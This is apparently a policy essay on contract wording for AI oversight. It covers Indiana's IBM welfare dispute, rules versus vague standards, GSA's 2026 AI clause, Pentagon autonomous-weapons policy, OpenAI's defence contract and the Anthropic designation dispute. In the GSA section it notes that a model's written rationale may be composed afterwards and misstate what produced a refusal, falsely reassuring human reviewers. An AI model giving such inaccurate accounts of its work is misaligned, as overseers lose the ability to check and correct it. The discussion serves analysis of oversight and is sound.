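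In 2014 the state's Court of Appeals reversed this decision. According to The Indiana Lawyer's *Appeals court*, the court looked to the Policy Objectives for the "heart of this contract", which it took to be serving the poor in compliance with federal law. On that approach, a general statement of purpose would have been the main measure of IBM's work.

The Indiana Supreme Court's *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016) also found a material breach, but for different reasons. The judges held that a contract's own test for material breach replaces the general legal one, so they measured IBM against the contract's performance standards. Under the contract, the Policy Objectives could not create duties by themselves. They still counted as one factor, because one of the eight standards was IBM's effort to help achieve them.

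The missed timeliness targets also counted. Paying for a missed target did not excuse it, because the contract expressly kept the state's right to terminate. The state's dissatisfaction counted if a reasonable person in its position would have been dissatisfied, and IBM's executives had admitted that the state had reason to be. The recession and the floods did not excuse IBM, which had not used the contract's procedures for requesting changes or giving notice of a disaster. The failures were enough only when taken together.

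A commitment to "meaningful human oversight" in a list of aims may add nothing to the supplier's duties, but if the buyer makes the same words a performance standard, a court can count failures against the supplier. A numerical target tied to payment is easier still to enforce, though only if it is in effect at the time, and Indiana's accuracy measures never were. Indiana also won partly on problems that had no numerical target, such as confusing call centres and wrongful removals from benefits, and its loose satisfaction standard helped with those.

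Almost ten years after Indiana ended its contract with IBM, the Indiana Supreme Court's *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (2019) upheld damages of $128 million for the state. IBM was entitled to about $49.5 million for equipment and for subcontracts that the state had taken over, so it owed a net $78.2 million.

Most of the damages covered a replacement system that restored face-to-face contact in local offices. Justice Slaughter dissented on this point because IBM had never agreed to build that system. He warned that suppliers would now either avoid the state or charge more for the risk of unexpected duties. A supplier might well respond the same way to an undefined oversight clause.

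### Why parties leave terms vague

Writing a definition also costs money, so a vague term is sometimes the better choice. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) supplies the usual framework. A rule's content is set before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, gets its content afterwards, when someone applies it to a particular driver. Rules cost more to write than standards but less to enforce. Kaplow favours standards if a law has to cover many different circumstances, because writing a rule for each would be expensive. He favours rules if the same situation comes up often, because a rule written once can be applied each time.

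The benefits office handles about 150,000 claims a year if it is open 250 days, and most raise the same few questions, so there is a strong case for a rule. A standard fits better in a government-wide policy such as OMB's.

Scott and Triantis apply this idea to contracts. The parties can pay at the front end, by negotiating exact terms, or at the back end, by litigating over vague ones. They may never have to pay the back-end cost, because most contracts end without a lawsuit and many disputes settle. A vague term also lets a court choose a measure with the benefit of hindsight.

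A brewer sold its brand and distribution network to another brewer, Falstaff, partly in exchange for 50 cents on every barrel sold over six years. Falstaff promised its "best efforts" to keep sales high, but the contract did not define the phrase. When the seller sued, the judge compared Falstaff's sales with those of two similar brewers. The parties could have written that comparison into the contract, but leaving the phrase undefined saved them the trouble of choosing it in advance.

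Precise terms can also fail. Eastern Air Lines agreed to buy jet fuel from Gulf Oil at a price tied to a published figure for crude oil. After the 1970s oil crisis, government regulation caused that figure to diverge from the market price, and the court refused to choose another. The parties could have avoided this by naming the figure "or any other appropriate index". An oversight clause could similarly combine a test for the current product with a general duty that still applies if the technology makes the test useless.

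*Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (Choi and Triantis, 2010) makes a stranger argument for vagueness. It studies clauses that let a buyer back out of a company takeover if the target suffers a "material adverse change". Lawyers called for numeric thresholds after the September 2001 attacks and again after the 2008 financial crisis. The parties mostly kept the vague wording, which Choi and Triantis think may have been the right choice.

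A threshold such as a fall in share price is cheap to check but often wrong, since the price can fall while the company is sound. A vague clause leads to an expensive lawsuit, but the expense can be useful because it screens out weak claims. If the buyer walks away, a seller who knows the company is sound has more confidence of winning than one who knows it is failing, and so is more willing to pay for a lawsuit.

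This works only if the court is right more often than chance, the cost of suing is neither too high nor too low compared with the amount at stake, and the party deciding whether to sue knows the truth. Choi and Triantis show that vagueness can help in this way, but they do not compare it with other solutions. The third condition looks doubtful for AI oversight. A benefits office can watch its own caseworkers, but it may know much less than the supplier about what the software doesn't show them.

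Parties can also choose vague terms for less admirable reasons. In *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language*, Thomas (2023) first asks whether a vague term would give the drafter a material strategic advantage, and recommends vagueness if it would. A supplier can use "human in the loop" this way to sell a cheap button as supervision, and a public buyer can use it to reassure voters without hiring reviewers.

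Other branches of Thomas's tree are more useful to a buyer acting in good faith. Thomas suggests vague wording, sometimes with precise examples, when precise wording would let the other side get around the rule. That suits oversight quite well. To stop caseworkers from opening documents without reading them, the benefits office might add a general duty of genuine review and give the log test as one example. Thomas recommends precise wording for a provision central to what the parties want done.

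Vague terms might even benefit people outside the contract. Improbable Research's *'Optimally Vague' contracts and their benefits to society* (2018) quotes a working paper, co-written by the economist Giacomo Ponzetto, which argues that disputes over vague clauses produce precedents and so make later contracts more complete. A dispute over "human in the loop" would have to reach judgment to have this effect, because a private settlement sets no precedent for other buyers.

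The best case for a vague oversight clause is therefore that the buyer's uses vary too much for one rule, the technology will change during the contract, and a competent judge can decide later what was reasonable. All three are plausible for a ten-year contract covering many agencies. But Scott and Triantis add that a court's hindsight helps if the uncertainty clears up before the supplier has to perform, because the supplier can then predict what the court will require. If the supplier has to invest early, hindsight may do harm. An AI supplier designs its screens, locks and logs near the start, long before anyone knows which errors reviewers will miss.

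Scott and Triantis also assume two parties with similar knowledge who share the gains from a well-written contract. US city employees have said they know less about AI products than the vendors, and the people whose claims the system processes take no part in the negotiation. A vague clause saves both signatories money at the front end, but much of the back-end cost falls on those claimants.

### A clause that nobody could explain

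All these theories treat vagueness as a choice, but sometimes the parties have only copied the vague wording. For decades, lawyers put a promise into government bonds that the debt would rank *pari passu*, Latin for "on equal footing". In a company's debt, the promise has a clear purpose, because if the company goes bankrupt, the lender shares its assets equally with other unsecured lenders. A country cannot go through bankruptcy, so the clause's purpose in a government bond was unclear. For *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* (2013), Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott (of Scott and Triantis) interviewed bond lawyers, who could not agree on what the clause meant.

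In 2000 the hedge fund Elliott Associates, which held unpaid debt that Peru had guaranteed, argued that a promise of equal ranking meant equal payment, so Peru could not pay its other creditors while leaving Elliott out. A Brussels appeals court heard only Elliott's side and blocked Peru from paying those creditors through the clearing house Euroclear. Peru settled for more than $50 million to avoid a default.

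Most drafters kept the clause anyway, and it later caused a much bigger problem for Argentina. Argentina had defaulted in 2001, and most of its creditors later exchanged their bonds for new ones worth less. NML Capital, an affiliate of Elliott, refused. In 2012 a federal judge in New York ordered Argentina to pay NML whenever it paid the holders of the new bonds, and an appeals court agreed that Argentina had broken the clause. It relied partly on Argentina's version of the wording, which mentioned payment as well as ranking, and partly on a law Argentina had passed against paying the holdouts. Argentina defaulted again in 2014 and settled with the main holdouts for billions of dollars in 2016.

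The International Capital Market Association, a trade body, published a new model clause in August 2014. It keeps the equal ranking but makes clear that the country does not have to pay all its creditors equally. Bonds already on the market kept the old wording.

Model clauses on oversight can spread in the same way. If the European Commission adds the missing list to Article 7 of its clauses, the contracts of buyers who have already copied the article will still lack the list.

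## How did one US government clause change over three versions?

The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, spent much of 2026 writing an AI clause. GSA negotiates large standing contracts that agencies across the government use to place orders, so the clause's wording affects agencies that did not help draft it. Tillipman (2026), in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA's Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, notes that these contracts can cover tens of billions of dollars of purchases a year and expects other agencies to use the clause as a template.

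GSA published a first draft on 6 March, replaced it on 17 June, and issued the final wording at the end of September. The clause kept its number, GSAR 552.239-7001, but GSA changed its title, scope and several key terms. The final version defines "government usage context", which both drafts left undefined, and omits most of the earlier language on "unbiased AI principles". GSA's treatment of the term "human oversight" was less satisfactory.

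### From draft to class deviation

GSA released the March draft through its routine process for updating the Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts with commercial suppliers. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) points out that this was not traditional rulemaking and that suppliers at first had only two weeks to comment. GSA published the second draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), gave the public until 3 August to comment.

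GSA then issued the clause as a class deviation, an approved departure from its regulation that covers a whole class of contracts. Under the memo *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), contracting officers may use the new wording immediately and must use it from its effective date, which for the AI clause was 19 October. They can also add it to an existing contract if the supplier gets something in return. The wording stays in force until GSA withdraws it or adopts it through formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, so suppliers have to comply with a clause that GSA may still rewrite. GSA does not plan to publish marked-up comparisons of its old and new rules and encourages people to make their own with AI tools.

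The March draft applied to any contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". In June, GSA narrowed this to contracts in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, processes government data. It exempted LLM features that were "incidental" to the purchase, but Tillipman objected that GSA gave no definition, factors or examples for applying that word. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the October clause covers chatbots, agentic systems, document tools and similar products if the LLM is a material feature and handles government data. "Material feature" is also open to interpretation, but contracting officers now have examples to start from. The clause no longer covers tools that a contractor uses only internally, according to the FedScoop article *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will,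 2026).

| | March draft | June draft | October clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Any contract for AI capabilities | An LLM processes government data | The government buys a product in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| "Government usage context" | Undefined | Undefined | Defined |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow two listed principles | The same principles, without the "commercial efforts" limit | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
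| Suspension | Until the supplier resolves the performance issues | Until the supplier resolves the performance issues | At any time |
| Other companies | The main contractor answers for its service providers | Duties for four roles in the supply chain | Duties for subcontractors that handle government data |

### What "human oversight" made suppliers build

The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) required suppliers to provide "a means for the Government to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability". It defined none of these words. Under GSA's regulation, undefined words keep "their common dictionary meaning". The dictionary meaning of oversight is supervision, and a supplier can't work out from that what to put on a caseworker's screen.

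The draft was more specific about records. If a system reasons in steps, retrieves documents or works as an agent, it had to summarise what it did between receiving the input and producing the output. At minimum, it had to provide:

- a summary of its intermediate actions and decision points;
- its choice of model, if it routes work between several, and the reason for that choice;
- how it retrieved information, with links to its sources and relevant excerpts.

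Suppose the benefits office buys a system that retrieves a claimant's payslips, sends the claim to one of two models, and proposes a refusal. The supplier would have to build a record of those steps, with an explanation of why the system chose that model and a link to each payslip. A tester could then open 100 refusals and fail the product if any lacked a link to its sources, and a caseworker who doubts a refusal could check it much faster by opening the linked payslips.

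But every item on the list is for traceability, and none gives a person a way to intervene. All five benefits systems described earlier could comply. The "confirm all" system would need a better log but could keep its single button, because the draft required the summary to appear in the user interface only "as applicable".

The draft did not specify who reviews an output, whether the system must wait for that person, how long they have, or whether they can stop the system. The government could suspend use of the system, but that contractual right belongs to the agency, and a caseworker cannot use it to block a single doubtful refusal. The European model clauses are better here because they at least require controls for overriding an output and halting the system.

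A supplier could reasonably reply that reviewing is the agency's job. GSA seems to have agreed, since the supplier only had to provide "a means" for the government to do it. The draft's "eyes off" rule also kept the supplier's own employees from reading government data, except where strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. The agency would therefore normally have to provide the reviewers, and it may not have them. In October, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency in that position might accept a log as its "means" of oversight and assign nobody to read it.

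An agency that wanted more than this would have had to write a separate requirement. Under the draft, the parties to an individual order could revise the paragraphs on data rights, privacy, portability and model changes, but not the one that contained human oversight.

Human oversight was one of six topics at a GSA public listening session on 14 July, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Summaries may falsely reassure the reviewer. If a language model misreads a payslip, it may well write "income checked against payslip" in its summary, because the same misreading causes both the refusal of the claim and the summary. The refusal then looks better supported than it is, and a caseworker with two minutes for the claim will probably not open the payslip.

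Some of the records carry less of this risk because ordinary software can log which documents the system retrieved and which model handled the claim at the time. A written rationale is more doubtful, because a model may compose it afterwards and it may not match what produced the result. The March draft required summaries but set no standard for their accuracy, so a supplier could comply without checking them against the logs.

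According to Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding Requirements for Government Contractors* (2026), the June draft still required human-oversight and traceability tools. Will's account of the October changes covers data, neutrality and subcontractors but does not mention human oversight, so it does not show whether GSA kept the earlier wording.

### How "government usage context" got a definition

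The term "government usage context" helped determine what a supplier could learn from its government customers and then use elsewhere. Both drafts treated a system's outputs, including its logs and metadata, as government data, which a supplier could not use to improve its products for other customers. They made an exception for technical data such as token counts and processing times, but only if the data contained no "government usage context".

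Tillipman showed why a supplier could not confidently apply this exception. A spike in activity at one agency, or heavy use of one feature, might reveal what the agency is working on. The exception might therefore cover a record in one case but not cover the same kind of record in another. In the benefits office, a log of how many seconds pass before a caseworker accepts a refusal could count as a processing time, which the supplier may keep, or as information about how the office works.

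She also thought it was unwise to wait for a court to settle the meaning, because the supplier classifies each record first. Neither draft required the supplier to document its decisions or the reasons for them, and the government could request only documents that already existed. By the time anyone asked, the supplier might have reused or deleted the data.

The right answer does depend on the system and the agency, but Tillipman argues that "fact-sensitive does not mean standardless". Whether a price is "fair and reasonable" also depends on the facts, and federal purchasing rules give officers ways to analyse it. For usage context, she proposed three questions about each record or pattern:

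1. Would the information be missing, or look different, if the government had not used the system under the contract?
2. Does it show something about the government's own work, such as its priorities or methods, as well as the system's performance?
3. If one record alone shows nothing of the kind, could someone reasonably draw a "material inference" about the government's nonpublic work from several records together?

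She had suggested a test of this kind at the July listening session and published it in August. The October definition is very similar. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* summarises usage context as a record, or several records together, that exists because the government used the LLM under the contract. The record must also reveal how the government works or reasonably support a material inference about its nonpublic activities, workloads, priorities or methods.

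Will (2026) says in *'Hallelujah'* that the definition resembles Tillipman's comments, but does not say that GSA took it from her. A GSA spokesperson credited feedback from "stakeholders" in general. Tillipman was "obviously thrilled", though she thought a lot of work remained.

Under the new definition, the log of caseworkers' response times in the benefits office example is fairly clearly usage context, because it exists only through the office's use of the system and shows how the office reviews claims. The supplier therefore cannot treat the log as its own technical data.

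Tillipman had asked GSA to choose how significant an inference has to be, and "material" sets only a rough threshold. She also wanted GSA to specify what a supplier must show if the government challenges a classification, which a definition alone cannot do.

Another of Tillipman's cases matters for human oversight. Suppose the supplier learns from the log that caseworkers approve nearly everything within three seconds, and it redesigns the office's review screen. If it then applies what it learned about review screens to the product it sells to everyone, is it still using government data? Tillipman wanted the clause to specify when a general lesson stops being government data. She also wanted it to let suppliers prove that they had developed an idea independently, for example with dated plans or separate teams. She borrowed this approach from the rules on conflicts of interest among contractors.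 Without such a rule, a cautious supplier might avoid studying how its reviewers behave, or might fix nominal review for only one customer.

### "Unbiased AI" without a measure

An executive order of July 2025 requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". The March draft told suppliers to make "commercial efforts" to follow two of these principles, by making the system truthful when users asked for facts and keeping it a neutral tool that did not favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion".

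The clause gave the government more ways to enforce these principles than to enforce human oversight. The government could test the system at any time with its own benchmarks, which it did not have to disclose. If it ended the contract for cause because the supplier had broken the principles, the supplier would owe the reasonable costs of taking the system out of use. But GSA set no pass mark and did not specify which questions a neutral system should be able to answer or how it should answer them, so a supplier could fail a test without having known what it required.

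GSA made the June draft stricter in one way by dropping the words "commercial efforts", according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. But the draft also softened the consequences. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists a cap on the supplier's liability for removal costs and a right to written notice and time to fix a problem before termination for cause. The software industry group BSA still called the principles infeasible to implement, and the Association for Competitive Technology (2026) asked GSA to clarify them.

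In October, GSA removed the list of principles and the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments". A supplier must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". The model must also acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Tillipman responded "Hallelujah" and told Will that the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually.

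The clause now mentions the "unbiased AI principles" only where it still requires suppliers to provide related documents and testing methods on request. It no longer lists the principles, so a supplier would presumably look for them in the executive order. The government also keeps the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but told Will that she did not know what that phrase meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thought that officials could still interpret the new wording broadly to put pressure on a vendor, but he considered it a better balance than the drafts because much less of the language remained.

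"Reasonable efforts" at least gives a supplier something to document, such as how it tested the model for accuracy and what it did about the results. GSA also made the missing measure matter less to the government, which can now suspend use at any time. Under the drafts, the government could suspend the system until the supplier had satisfactorily addressed "performance issues", so the two sides could dispute whether the supplier had done so. Suppliers now have less protection against an arbitrary decision, though GSA caps their liability for removal costs after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order.

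### Suppliers that did not make the model

Many companies that sell AI to the government build their products on someone else's model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, argues in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors therefore cannot guarantee a model's neutrality or force its developer to disclose the intermediate steps behind an answer. If the developer returns only a finished answer, the contractor has no record of the model's reasoning to pass on.

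Flowdown, the passing of contract duties to a company's suppliers, caused a related problem. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the June draft placed duties on developers, operators, integrators and service providers across the supply chain, including some that might have no contract with the government. A contractor that downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, may never deal with the model's developer. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called flowdown to such developers unworkable. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and releases models, told GSA that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship".

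GSA largely accepted this argument. Under the October clause, the duties extend only to subcontractors that handle government data. The main contractor remains responsible overall, and must use its best efforts to vet AI subcontractors and report any material violation within 72 hours. A developer whose model runs entirely on the contractor's own servers may never handle government data, and so may have no duties to the contractor under the clause.

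Suppliers also worried about costs. Most AI products the government buys are commercial, and Tillipman notes that rules only the government imposes may require separate systems, new controls and new commitments from a company's own suppliers. She does not think GSA should therefore give in, since protecting government data may be worth the cost. But suppliers can estimate the cost of complying with a rule only if they can tell what it requires. PSC asked for a phased timeline and lighter compliance burdens. In October the Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, welcomed many of the changes but warned that parts of the clause could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

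The objection about control is persuasive for a model's internal reasoning and political neutrality, but much weaker for human review. Whichever model it uses, the company that builds the benefits software decides how the queue works, what the caseworker sees, and whether a refusal can go out before anyone has opened the file. It could build a lock and an access log without help from the model's developer. The Coalition complained about intermediate steps, the most specific part of the oversight paragraph. Suppliers had little commercial reason to complain that the paragraph left out the reviewer, since adding one would give them more to build.

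Some private buyers may now borrow from the clause. In November, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommended copying the terms that combine notice of a model change with access to the new model and tests run by the buyer. The March draft required the supplier to make only a "reasonable effort" to give an agency 30 days to try a major new version before the old one was withdrawn, and 15 days for a minor one. These terms were meant for testing the model, but a buyer could also use the time to check whether its reviewers still catch errors, because a new model may make different mistakes from the ones they have learned to look for.

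## What do military AI contracts require of humans?

OMB's rules for buying AI do not apply to national security systems, so military contracts take their oversight wording from other sources. For weapons, the main source is Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. Its key phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2026 OpenAI signed a contract whose limit on autonomous weapons depends on Department policy, which requires less than many people think.

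### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) permits weapons with a human in, on or out of the loop. It calls a weapon semi-autonomous if an operator selects its targets, and autonomous if it can select and engage them by itself, whether or not an operator can step in.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, which news reports often get wrong. It adds that "human judgment" means broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander could meet that requirement by studying an area, setting a boundary and a time limit, and then launching a weapon that picks its own targets. Breaking Defense reported that when the Department released the 2023 version of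 the policy, an official told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

The terms "judgment", "control" and "in the loop" are easy to confuse because they sound interchangeable. The directive's glossary defines "operator", "failure" and "fielding", but not "appropriate levels of human judgment".

The US government has defended this flexibility. In a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it called "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation. That is a fair point, because a ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, and waiting for an officer to approve every shot could let the missile sink the ship.

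The directive is stricter about procedure. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different three must approve it again before the military fields it. Before fielding, they must verify, among other things, that:

- the Department has demonstrated that the weapon's controls, training and doctrine allow appropriate levels of human judgment;
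- testers have assessed its reliability under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do;
- trained operators can readily understand it, see its status, and switch its functions on and off;
- lawyers have completed a legal review.

Another rule, which comes close to being testable, requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or request more input. A tester can set a boundary and a time limit and check whether the weapon exceeds either.

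Nobody can test "appropriate levels of human judgment" in that way. The directive sets no minimum for the time an operator has, the information the operator sees, or the share of the weapon's mistakes the operator should catch. It does require officials to develop "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of these weapons that are not AI, and for putting the Department's ethical principles for AI into practice. But the first of those principles is that personnel should use "appropriate levels of judgment and care", so whoever writes the tests still has to work from the undefined word "appropriate".

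Many systems are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised weapons that strike objects such as missiles to defend bases, ships or vehicles from incoming attacks. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", though Congress now requires notice of each waiver.

The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons. This exclusion matters more to AI companies because a language model that reads intelligence reports and suggests targets might not count as a weapon. A House version of the annual defence bill would require the Department to write guidelines for AI that recommends targets or otherwise materially influences the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* suggests going further by treating the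 kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system in its own right.

### The revision due in September

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. It gave the Department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. The Department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

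The Department must tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days if it changes the directive, but it doesn't have to tell anyone else. DefenseScoop (2026) describes the Department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it has applied the directive to particular weapons. Outsiders therefore can't learn what "appropriate" means from past decisions the way they could from court rulings.

Congress may supply some of the missing detail. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that keeps the phrase but adds conditions. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), a system would have to let human operators supervise it, give them ways to intervene or end an attack, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. It would also have to provide adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind its choice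 of targets.

A tester could fail a weapon that had no way to end an attack or kept no record of why it chose a target. But the draft sets no thresholds, so a system with one operator supervising fifty drones might comply. The House version is less specific and leaves more for the Department to decide. Both versions also depend on testers, and the Department's budget request would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds. *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026) reports that Congress was still considering safeguards in late October.

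### The OpenAI clause, taken apart

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Department of War's classified work. It has not published the whole contract, but its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains what the company calls the relevant language.

| Wording | What it adds | What it borrows |
|---|---|---|
| Use for "all lawful purposes" | Permission for any legal use | The law |
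| No use to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Department policy "requires human control" | A breach of contract if the Department breaks such a rule | The rule, and whether one exists |
| No taking over of other high-stakes decisions that "require approval by a human decisionmaker" | The same | The approval requirement |
| Rigorous testing "Per DoD Directive 3000.09 (dtd 25 January 2023)" | Possibly a promise to keep the 2023 testing rules | The testing rules |

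The autonomous weapons clause in OpenAI's contract with the Department requires human control only where a law or policy outside the contract requires it. If the Department ignores such a requirement, it also breaches the contract, and OpenAI can terminate.

The wording of the directive therefore matters. It requires human *judgment*, which the Congressional Research Service explains is not the same as manual control. On that reading, the clause may forbid very little today. The word "independently" narrows the clause further, because a model that proposes targets for an officer to approve is not directing anything independently, however quickly the officer approves them. OpenAI's own summary is much broader. It lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" as a red line and does not mention what policy requires.

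The limit borrowed from Directive 3000.09 also changes if the Department rewrites the directive, and nobody has to amend the contract or ask OpenAI. Within days of the announcement, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI objected that "DOW can, of course, change its own policies whenever it wants." Three months later, the President ordered the Department to revise the directive.

### Can a contract freeze the law?

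OpenAI had anticipated the objection. It wrote that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Department must keep to those standards even if the laws or policies change. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, confirmed that the company used "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that the published wording does not fix the law as it stood at an earlier date. A reference to lawful purposes normally means whatever is lawful when someone carries out the contract. Parties who want the earlier law to apply use a "freezing" clause, found mostly in international investment agreements, and the published wording has none. Howard and Versweyveld read the sentence about the 2023 directive as a description of existing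 policy that doesn't make the directive part of the contract.

Howard and Versweyveld also cite Supreme Court cases spanning more than a century. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), regulators had promised favourable accounting treatment to savings banks that took over failing ones, and Congress later abolished that treatment. The banks' contracts told them to follow "all applicable" statutes and regulations. According to Howard and Versweyveld, the ruling meant that this phrase covered future laws as well as existing ones, though the government could owe damages for the change. In an older case, a railway had given a couple free lifetime passes in 1871 to settle their injury claims. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Court refused to make the railway honour the couple's.

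Their reading of the wording is persuasive, but they overstate what the old cases prove. In the railway case, a new law prohibited what the contract had promised, whereas OpenAI's critics fear a new policy that permits more. The Department could follow a looser policy and still keep a stricter promise to OpenAI, because a policy that allows autonomous weapons would not require it to build them with OpenAI's models. The parties could therefore have written a limit that stayed in force even if the directive changed.

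Howard and Versweyveld doubt that a court would enforce a freezing clause against the government even if the contract had one. Under the sovereign acts doctrine, the government is not liable to its contractors for the effects of its public and general acts. An act of Congress clearly qualifies, but it is less clear that a department's revision of its own weapons policy would.

OpenAI's best argument that the contract fixes the 2023 version of the directive is probably that it cites the directive by date. Courts avoid readings that leave words useless, and there is little reason to write "dtd 25 January 2023" unless the version matters. But the date appears in the sentence about testing, so a court could hold the Department to the 2023 testing rules and still let the limit on autonomous weapons follow current policy. Even if a court held the Department to the whole 2023 directive, it would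 require only "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard that already allows weapons that choose their own targets.

In March, after public criticism, the parties added a firmer limit that bars the Department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The clause also opens with a reference to applicable laws, and it covers only intentional use, but it forbids a specific act itself rather than depending on another rule to forbid it. The parties announced no similar change for weapons.

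### OpenAI's other safeguards

OpenAI also replies that the contract is only one layer of protection. Its models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a drone's own computer. It uses classifiers, smaller models that check for forbidden uses and can block them, and has engineers and safety researchers with security clearances "in the loop". In a post quoted in *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026), Mulligan argued that such technical controls are "often more reliable than contract clauses".

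She has a point, because a classifier can stop a request before it does any harm, while a contract clause helps only after OpenAI discovers a violation, and only if it is willing to confront a very large customer. OpenAI has also had to build these controls, but the clause about human control does not require it to build anything.

Each of them has a gap, though. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would have to run its model at the edge, meaning on or near the weapon itself. That is plausible for a drone that has lost its connection, but according to Glover, an unnamed source told The Verge that much of the kill chain runs on large models in the cloud. If so, OpenAI's model could find and track a target from the cloud for a weapon that fires by itself.

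If OpenAI's classifiers follow the contract, they block only what current policy forbids. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety systems, so it could choose to block more, but NSPM-11 may make this harder. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum calls for contracts that prevent vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. Crowell & Moring reports that it also covers material modifications. If OpenAI's contract included such a term, the Department could object to an update that makes the model refuse more requests.

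OpenAI does not specify whether the cleared staff see individual requests, how quickly they see them, or whether they can stop one. It does say that its researchers will "help improve systems over time", which fits the machine-learning sense of "in the loop" and need not involve seeing live requests.

### The dispute with Anthropic

OpenAI got its contract on the day negotiations with its rival Anthropic collapsed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had signed a $200 million contract with the Department in July 2025. It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept its prohibitions on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

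On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

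The company believed that today's models were too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons and that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians, but it accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. It objected to mass domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, however well the technology worked. The government argued that a private company has no right to dictate how the country conducts national security operations. According to Mulligan, the Department objected to suppliers governing its operational decisions through usage policies, not to what a model refused to do.

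On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that the Department's use of Claude was "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Glover notes that the government usually reserves this label for companies from adversarial nations. OpenAI, which had just won the competing contract, told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk.

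Anthropic sued in two courts because the Department had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, under a 2018 law on government supply-chain security, by two votes to one. The majority found that the Department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk under that law. Anthropic disagreed and was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

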